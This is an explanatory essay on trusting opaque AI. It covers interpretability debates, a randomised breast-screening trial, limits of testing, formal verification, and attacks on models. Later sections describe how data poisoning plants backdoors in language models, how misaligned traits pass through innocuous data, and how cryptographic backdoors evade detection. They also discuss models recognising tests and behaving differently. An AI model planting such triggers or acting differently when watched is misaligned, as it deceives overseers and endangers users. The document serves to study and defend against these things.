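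Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The tool helped much less on models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all when the researchers had also used their stronger concealment method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical models with planted biases, where an AI auditor detected racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. Without internal tools, the auditor's success correlated at 0.79 with how readily the model put its bias into words. A high score in an auditing experiment may therefore reflect the planted behaviour as much as the auditor's ability, and a naturally occurring fault might be easier or harder to find than any of the planted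 ones. Models that recognise tests add a further difficulty.

### Alchemy or early science?

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, accepted an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, with a talk that compared machine learning to alchemy because its methods often worked without anyone knowing why. According to the news article *Google AI Expert*, he argued that AI had become too important to society for people to develop it so carelessly. He and several colleagues later suggested remedies, such as removing the parts of a new algorithm one at a time to see which ones matter, and running basic sanity tests on the results. Both are ordinary controlled experiments, so his complaint was partly that researchers weren't doing them.

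Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called the comparison insulting and wrong. His main argument in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* is that the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory does damage. By his account, researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years because nobody could prove that training them would succeed, although it worked in practice.

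LeCun's history is a good reason not to wait for a theory before building things. It answers Rahimi's worry about relying on them less well, since early steam boilers sometimes exploded. That worry has persisted as the technology has improved, and in 2026 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL warned that understanding of AI was lagging behind its capabilities.

Another reply is that scientists can study a black box by experiment. Biologists learned a great deal about animal behaviour while knowing almost nothing about what individual neurons were doing. Crooked Timber (2026), drawing on the work of Paul Humphreys, gives the example of Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate results from large numbers of random samples. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they were in practice too complicated for anyone to follow. A network trained on X-rays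 is only partly comparable, because it doesn't start from equations that people have already tested. A simulation usually does, so physicists have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on following every step.

The comparison with animals is better, though in some ways it understates what experimenters can do with a network. They can copy it exactly, record every activation, change any weight and run the same trial a thousand times. In the COVID-19 work, DeGrave and colleagues found a cause of failure without understanding most of the network. But AI companies replace their models all the time, whereas a biologist can expect mice to be much the same in ten years. Nguyen similarly writes that the field of AI produces the objects it studies, so what researchers are trying to explain is always changing.

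He also thinks the word "alchemy" should be used more carefully, because medicine and neuroscience have large gaps in their theories and nobody calls them alchemy. The difference, he thinks, is that biologists usually know whether to look for an answer in the molecules, the cells or the whole organism. With a neural network, researchers often don't know whether to look at single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training procedure or the data. In the COVID-19 case the answer was in the data, and a researcher who studied only the network's design would have missed it.

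Some researchers expect a proper theory of deep learning fairly soon. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that one is already emerging and calls it "learning mechanics". It would predict the course of training from mathematical first principles, and its relationship to mechanistic interpretability would be roughly that of physics to biology. The evidence includes simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, and theories of how to choose settings such as the learning rate, which Nguyen also counts among the field's few real predictive successes. These results make a theory of training look achievable, but nobody can yet use them to predict that a network trained on two collections of X-rays will come to depend on the style of a letter in the corner.

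## Whether test results can replace understanding

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists still prescribe lithium without knowing for certain why it steadies mood. They rely on good evidence that patients benefit. Some philosophers think people should treat opaque AI the same way and use a system for a job if careful tests show that it does the job better than the alternatives, even if no one can explain it.

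Medicine also shows that relying on a plausible explanation can harm patients. For decades, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle under it, on the theory that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Trials later showed that smaller operations worked as well. Researchers also had plausible reasons to think that beta-carotene would prevent lung cancer, but in a large trial, people who took it with vitamin A got lung cancer more often than those who took neither. A hospital may likewise harm patients if it insists on a model people can understand when an opaque one catches more disease.

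Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and can often get that in other ways. A bank can check whether its loan model treats women worse without examining the model's weights, either by comparing error rates for men and women or by changing the sex on old applications and rerunning them. Such tests work well for detecting discrimination, at least against groups that somebody thinks to check, but they are less useful to an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her, because she wants the explanation itself.

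### Reliability as a reason to believe

The formal version of the argument is called computational reliabilism. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) developed it for computer simulations, which often have far too many steps for anyone to check. It builds on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. If the machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Likewise, a scientist is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

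Goldman did not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons for thinking so, and list four sources of them:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result.
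3. A record of past successes and failures.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Much of the first source is unavailable when the theory is applied to trained networks instead of simulations. A programmer can check that a weather simulation solves the equations for moving air. Nobody has equations for the right loan decision, so a bank can't check its network this way and must rely mostly on comparing the network's outputs with known outcomes.

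The theory also has to specify what must be reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) points out that a person forms a belief by reading a system's output, and that two people may read it differently. In the paper's example, a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same software can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The paper also argues that how often a process must be right to count as reliable depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

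Another problem arises when a doctor and a model disagree about a patient. Reliabilism seems to imply that one should follow whichever is right more often. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) objects that the answer can depend on how broad a group of patients one uses for the comparison. A model might be right about 93% of all patients and the doctor about 90%, while for patients over 80 the model is right about 85% and the doctor about 92%. For an 85-year-old with a rare second illness, neither may have a useful record.

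### A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

The best example of testing in place of understanding is MASAI, a trial in Sweden's national breast screening programme. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a neural network sent low-risk and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and gave the radiologists advice as they read, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

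The full results came out in January 2026.

| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Women were randomly assigned to get AI or not, so differences between the women are unlikely to explain the results. Nobody had to know how the network scores a scan. The trial also avoids Schmidt and Blatt's objection, because it tested radiologists working with the software rather than the software alone.

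Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came from finding more cancers at screening, rather than from a drop in interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening. The figures in the table imply about 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 1.6 with it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports a 12% reduction, which was not statistically significant. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared before the next screening. If the number of interval cancers had not fallen, the share found at screening would still have risen to about 78%.

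Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone. The same position paper argues that this is not the main explanation, since most were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such tumours early probably helps, but only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar result from German practice, where, among 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it. But that study was not randomised, and programmes use AI in different ways. In another Swedish study, AI replaced one of the two radiologists and the number of cancers found stayed about the same. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against averaging such trials because they were designed to answer different questions. A hospital that buys the MASAI software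 but uses it in place of a radiologist can't rely on MASAI's results.

### What connects a model to the world

High accuracy alone can be a poor reason to believe a model. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025), which extends computational reliabilism to machine learning, gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. It had an AUC of 0.954 on about 1,850 identity photographs. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the real labels matched some pattern in the photographs.

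Durán objects that nobody has scientific grounds for thinking a face reveals a criminal, however well a network sorts the photographs. The test with random labels can't distinguish a real sign of criminality from a shortcut like the letters on the COVID-19 X-rays. The labels were also doubtful, since they recorded whether the police wanted someone or a court had convicted them, which depends on the police and courts as well as the person.

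A network that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and cancerous may be just as opaque. But dermatologists already know that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, and they can check a diagnosis with a biopsy. The philosopher Emily Sullivan concludes from contrasts like this that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model is what she calls link uncertainty, rather than opacity. Doboszewski and Elder explain link uncertainty as a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about.

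Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, replies that Sullivan expects too much of these models. In Jensen's view, a model trained on real data does have an empirical basis, but people don't know the causes behind the patterns it finds. Those causes matter to anyone who wants to change an outcome as well as predict it. A model might correctly predict that patients with a certain test result will return to hospital, but doctors would still not know whether changing that result would prevent their return.

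In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) makes a similar distinction in reply to Humphreys, who feared that machine learning would push people out of the centre of science. Ratti says that scientists control a method to the extent that they can check its results against their field's standards and follow how it works. Cancer researchers can use an opaque model to sort tumours into types, because they can compare the types with clinical and laboratory measurements. They can't use it to explain how a cancer develops, because they can't match the parts of the model to genes and processes in a cell. Opacity therefore prevents scientists from achieving some aims but not others. But Ratti also thinks that convenient prediction tools draw biologists away from explanation, which they had considered their main aim, and accuracy tests would not reveal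 this shift.

Doboszewski and Elder explain when scientists can trust an opaque method. The Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes, collects sparse data that fit many different images of a black hole. Its scientists also collect data faster than they can analyse them. An image published in 2025, for example, used observations from 2021. Machine learning could speed up the analysis. Doboszewski and Elder would trust it for repeat observations if the training data cover a wide range of physical possibilities, scientists keep track of possible biases, and the method has first worked on objects already studied in other ways. For anything new, its results should also agree with those of independent methods.

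The condition about training data came partly from a failure. A network trained on galaxies from one computer simulation could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. It could not do this for galaxies from a different simulation, and because the network was opaque, nobody could easily tell why.

The last condition rules out some impressive results. PRIMO, a method that learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes, produced a much sharper picture of the black hole in the galaxy M87. Some of its detail is finer than the telescopes can resolve, so it comes from the simulations and no observation can yet confirm it. The simulations of the black hole at the centre of our own galaxy are themselves in doubt, because none of them matches all eleven observational constraints that astronomers compared them with.

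Doboszewski and Elder see their case as grounds for optimism about opaque methods elsewhere, since black holes are so hard to study. But astronomy is an easy case in another way because, as they acknowledge, a mistake about a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that when mistakes would do more harm, people need stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency about how it works.

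### What 3,000 successes prove

Suppose that a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

A tester who has seen 3,000 successes and no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For a large number of tests n, all successful, the limit is roughly 3/n.

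| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this allows in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower than the limit, but the tests alone don't show that. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%. A thousand mistakes in a million decisions may be fine for a spam filter, but not for a system that flies aircraft. Aviation regulators commonly want catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers can certify aircraft because they also understand the parts and can calculate how the parts will behave in untested conditions.

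The calculation also assumes the tests are independent. Suppose the 3,000 tests are scans from 30 hospitals, 100 from each, and the model either works or fails on all of a hospital's scans, depending on the hospital's scanner. Then there are only 30 independent tests, and the model could still fail at 9.5% of hospitals.

A single average can also hide inconsistency. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time.

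Testing a model once on each question can't show whether it always fails on the same few questions or occasionally fails on any of them. The difference matters to anyone who will use the model thousands of times without checking each answer. Users can learn to avoid questions the model always gets wrong, but not its occasional mistakes on questions it usually gets right.

### When the test differs from the job

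All these limits apply only to cases like the ones in the test. If 2% of the cases a system meets in use are of a kind the testers never included, it could fail on all of those cases even after 3,000 perfect tests, and its overall failure rate could be about 2.1% instead of 0.1%. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) therefore argues that a reliabilist should care about robustness as well as accuracy. The comparison with drugs is also weakest on distribution shift. Aspirin is the same molecule it was in the trials, but a hospital can buy a new scanner, and a company can update its model, after which the old test results are for a version no longer in use.

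Test results are even weaker evidence when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one input in a million makes a system fail, 3,000 random tests have a 99.7% chance of missing it. An attacker who finds that input can make the system fail every time. Adversarial examples and backdoors, which the next section covers, work this way. Schmidt and Blatt accept that attackers weaken the usual evidence of reliability, and say that testing may have to continue as long as a system is in use.

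A system may also behave differently because it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and to use their full pollution controls only then. The cars passed but polluted far more on the road. Engineers wrote that behaviour deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

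Language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, told them apart with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have become much more capable since then, so current ones would probably score higher.

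Test results can mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose that a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and that it recognises 99% of them. Only 30 of 3,000 tests would measure how it behaves in use, and 30 successes would be consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%. The testers would not know which 30 they were, or that the other 2,970 were uninformative. More tests of the same kind would help very little. Testers can make their tests more realistic, for instance by using real past conversations, but a better model may still notice the difference.

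### Proving instead of testing

Formal verification replaces the sample with a mathematical proof that covers every input in some range. In the loan network, the first hidden unit's output was 0.168 for an applicant with a debt share of 0.35. If her debt share ranged from 0.30 to 0.40 and nothing else changed, that output would lie between 0.098 and 0.238. A verifier can pass such ranges through the network layer by layer. If the final range stays below the cut-off of 0.5, the verifier has proved that the bank would refuse her at every debt share between 0.30 and 0.40.

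This method is fast, but the ranges it computes become wider than the true ones. Suppose two units always have the same output, somewhere between 0.098 and 0.238, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges computes a range of −0.14 to 0.14. After many layers, the ranges may be too wide to prove anything.

An exact method has to keep track of how the units depend on one another. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-and-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Any one pattern is easy to check because the network is linear within it, so the difficulty comes from the number of patterns.

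Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that no clever shortcut is likely to remove this difficulty in every case, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for all ReLU networks would also give fast methods for a huge family of other hard problems, and nobody has found one for any of them. The reason is that ReLU units can do logic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, this formula gives 1 when at least one of a, b and c is true, and 0 when none of them is:

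1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

"Not a" is 1 − a. With these two pieces, anyone can turn a logic puzzle made of many such conditions into a network that counts how many conditions are met. (Inputs between 0 and 1 would break the logic, but extra units can detect them because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is 0 or 1.) Proving that the count never reaches the number of conditions is the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. Puzzles of this kind are called 3-SAT, a standard example of an NP-hard problem.

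NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many real networks are easier to verify. Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. But GPT-2 XL, now an old and small language model, has about a thousand times as many neurons.

Besides size, another obstacle to a proof is that it needs an exact statement of what to prove, and nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a pedestrian". Researchers therefore often prove something narrower, such as that changing a picture by less than a certain amount will not alter the network's answer. A network with this property can still be wrong about the picture.

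### Checking the answer instead of the system

Sometimes people can check what a system produces without understanding how the system works. Anyone can confirm that 8,051 is 83 × 97 by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how someone found them. Mathematicians can now check long proofs in the same way. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from earlier steps and the accepted rules. AI models write proofs in Lean, and people usually can't follow how a model found one. They don't need to know this to decide whether the theorem is true, because the kernel rejects any proof with a gap in it.

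Formal proof checking avoids the problems with sampling. The kernel checks the whole proof, so it doesn't matter whether the model has a poor record, has never seen a similar problem or detects that it is being tested. People still have to trust the kernel, which is small enough for experts to examine. They also have to read the theorem's statement and definitions, because the kernel would accept a correct proof of a slightly different theorem. Even a correct proof of the right theorem may leave mathematicians with little idea of why it is true, much as Ratti's cancer researchers can sort tumours without explaining them.

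Few other tasks have a checker this good. Doboszewski and Elder describe a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope pictures. Volunteers had found 1,488 trails. A network trained on their work found 2,487 more candidates, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them. The astronomers could check every trail the network reported, but to find the ones it missed, they would have had to search the archive again. Durán's main example comes from medicine, where a system searched biomedical data and suggested baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Doctors can test such a suggestion in a clinical trial without knowing how the system arrived at it, but the trial takes months and needs hundreds of patients.

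A bank can check its decisions to lend, because it eventually learns whether the borrowers repay, but it never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

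## Attacks on learned models, and why the damage is hard to find

Attackers can target a model while it is in use or while it is being trained. Attacks on a model in use rely on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that the model gets them wrong. In the leading example in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center, a few pieces of tape make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Attacks on training usually rely on poisoning, which means planting examples in the training data to change what the model learns. The report points out that neither attack depends on a bug, so programmers can't fix the problem by correcting a line of code.

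Simple arithmetic explains much of the problem without a theory of concepts. The report instead attributes the problem to brittle patterns in the model and its lack of any real concept of a stop sign.

### How small changes add up

Suppose a model reads 1,000 numbers, such as the brightness of 1,000 points in a picture on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. A score above zero means "stop sign". An attacker who wants a higher score adds 0.01 to every input with a positive weight and subtracts 0.01 from every input with a negative weight. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, and together they add:

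1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1

A person would probably not notice such small changes in brightness, but a picture that scored −0.5 now scores 0.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. A tester who tried random noise might therefore conclude that the model was robust.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks fail in much the same way, because they behave almost linearly over short distances. The attacker uses the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel in place of the weights. A simple saliency map displays this same gradient. Near-linearity is probably only part of the explanation. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks also rely on patterns that people can't see but that help predict the right answer.

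The model with 1,000 weights is as readable as the bank's points table, since each input has a fixed effect on the score. Reading the weights even helps the attacker, who only needs to know which ones are positive. The weakness in this example comes from spreading a decision over many inputs, not from opacity. Suppose a second model gives ten inputs weights of 1 or −1 and ignores the rest. If the inputs vary independently and by equal amounts, the two models' scores vary equally from picture to picture. But the same attack moves the second model's score by only 10 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.1.

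The owner of a linear model can calculate the worst case in advance. The largest possible shift is 0.01 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so a decision that is more than 1 away from the cut-off is safe from changes of this size. For a neural network, finding the exact worst case is the NP-hard problem described in the previous section. And because the network is opaque, an owner who has found one adversarial example still doesn't know which parameters to change to fix the weakness.

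### Poisoning and backdoors

Attackers often use poisoning to install a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose someone who supplies old loan records to the bank adds invented borrowers who all worked for the same non-existent company and all repaid their loans. A model trained on these records might learn to approve anyone who names that company as their employer. Tests on ordinary applications would not reveal this, because no ordinary applicant names the company.

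In a points system, this backdoor would need its own row, perhaps giving 50 points for the company's name, and a clerk would notice it. The same backdoor in a large neural network might be a slight difference in thousands of parameters. Readability therefore protects better against backdoors than against adversarial examples.

Researchers who studied poisoning used to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make large models hard to poison, because they train on so much text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered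 at random through the training data, and repeated each set-up with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers added the trigger to 300 test passages and measured the rise in the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough at any size.

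| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training data, in tokens (words or parts of words) | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Share of the data in 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Gibberish after the trigger | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who needed 0.1% of the largest model's training data would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of this length. Extra clean text probably made so little difference partly because it never contained the trigger, so training on it did little to undo what the model had learned to produce after the trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example.

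The main experiment tested a very narrow behaviour, writing gibberish, which is only a nuisance. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. In smaller experiments, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their percentage, even when the clean fine-tuning data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant.

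Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It argues that the attacker's main problem has always been getting any chosen document into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed. The result is still a good reason to stop treating a dataset's size as protection.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything suspicious. A company that reads its data, or has another model read it, can catch poisoned data that is gibberish but may miss this kind. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) first described the effect, and a fuller version of the paper appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

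In the main experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved owls, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of them. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

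A more worrying experiment used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. Some of the misaligned answers called for crime and violence. Training a student on the teacher's correct solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers had filtered out any that looked misaligned.

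Hidden references to owls in the numbers probably don't explain how the trait passed between models. Student models didn't pick up the trait when they were given the same numbers in a prompt instead of being trained on them, and the trait usually failed to pass between different kinds of model. The main exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights.

A tiny model shows why shared starting weights matter. It multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results. The teacher and the student are both copies of this model, and both start with their parameters at 0. Training the teacher on the input (1, 2) moves its parameters to (0.1, 0.2), which raises its output for that input from 0 to 0.5. The student is trained only to copy the teacher's output for a different input, (−1, 1), which is 0.1. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate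 of 0.25, one step of gradient descent moves the student's parameters to (−0.05, 0.05). This raises the student's output for (1, 2) from 0 to 0.05, a small part of the teacher's increase, even though the student was not trained on that input.

The input (1, −1) would have had the same effect. The student learns nothing only from inputs for which the teacher's output hasn't changed, such as (2, −1). Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this for any neural network. If Δ is the teacher's change in parameters and J records how each output responds to each parameter, then with a squared-error loss the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Its overlap with Δ is proportional to |JΔ|², which can't be negative. A student with different starting weights would also copy differences unrelated to the trait. The theorem covers only one very small step, not how strong the effect will be after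 thousands.

Subliminal learning can be fragile in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models with public weights. LoRA reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to them. The effect was strongest when the correction was of intermediate complexity, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when it had the same system prompt in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when the test left the prompt out. The strongest original results came from OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes them, so nobody outside the company can check whether those results also depend on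 LoRA.

The effect can transmit part of a backdoor as well as a preference. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no names and no French, answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names. This student was also trained with LoRA, and on the probabilities the teacher gave to many possible next tokens, which contain more information than ordinary text. The experiment therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning would have the same result.

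Ordinary prose can carry a trait too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrased other texts. Training a student model on the paraphrases raised its preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points, even though strict checks had been used to make sure the meaning hadn't changed. Looking inside the student may be more useful than inspecting the text. In a similar experiment, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that a single direction in the model's activations carried the preference, but the researchers knew which preference to look for.

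### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Mathematical results give reason to doubt that better tools will eventually find every backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved two kinds of result about an attacker who trains a model for somebody else. Both concern efficient tests, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

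The first result applies to any model, but only if the tester can do nothing except submit inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that a program can check without the key. The attacker adds a check to the model that changes the output when an input carries a valid signature. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find such an input. If one code in 2¹²⁸ is valid, a billion random tests a second for a billion years would have about one chance in ten trillion of finding a valid code. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, which requires functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

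The second kind of result is stronger, because the tester can have all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on honest data and interferes only with its random numbers, which contain a hidden pattern. The proofs cover two kinds of simple network whose first layer is random and stays as it is. Each depends on a different assumption:

- For random Fourier features, no efficient method can solve "continuous learning with errors", which involves finding a hidden periodic pattern in noisy data.
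- For a random layer of ReLU units, no efficient method can solve a version of "sparse principal component analysis", which involves finding a few coordinates along which random data vary slightly more than they should.

Most cryptographers would accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them. The networks are also much simpler than a language model. A buyer could prevent the second attack by choosing the random numbers and checking that the trainer had used them.

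These attackers control the weights or the randomness of training, unlike an attacker who can only plant documents on the web. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that such an attacker can't get the same protection if the secret rule that defines a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples.

Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to label 1,000 examples as triggers or non-triggers, and a model learns from them. If the attack works, the model reacts to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so it has learned to recognise triggers. A defender with 1,000 examples labelled by the same rule can run the same training and get a second model that recognises triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, neither model can learn it. Basing the rule on a secret key doesn't change this, because the key affects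 the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender each trained on the same number of examples, including 10,000 triggers in the largest test.

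| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new lists | Defender's accuracy on new lists |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Weighted sum of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models got 82–87% of their training examples right, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule.

This is good news for defenders, but it depends on having a representative set of labelled triggers. Kaneko suggests that these could come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigations after an attack. In one experiment, a search tool looked for possible triggers made of one or more phrases, all of which had to appear together. It worked well for one or two phrases, needed more examples for three to eight, and mostly failed for ten. The tool also had the exact text the backdoored model would produce, which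 a real defender might not have.

An attacker who controls only data can therefore still hide a trigger by making it rare. The company that trained the 13-billion-parameter model had the 250 poisoned documents, but they were unmarked among 260 billion tokens. A firm that downloads the finished weights doesn't have the documents and can't know whether the attacker controlled only the data. Kaneko reports that Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone who edits weights directly can build cryptographic checks into a transformer.

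### What TrojAI measured

The largest practical test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. The testers built clean and backdoored models for several kinds of task, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters, and is fast but becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful method in the competition.

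The scores depended heavily on which backdoors the testers had planted. In a round on language models, the four best detectors had a perfect AUC of 1, but the test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The testers then tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors usually lowered the AUC by less than 0.05. But less reliable backdoors are still a threat, because an attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

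The triggers in the test were fixed phrases. The report's warning that language models are a "security crisis" for which older detection methods are obsolete is about triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which give a detector far more possibilities to search. This difference mostly accounts for the apparent conflict between the warning and the perfect scores.

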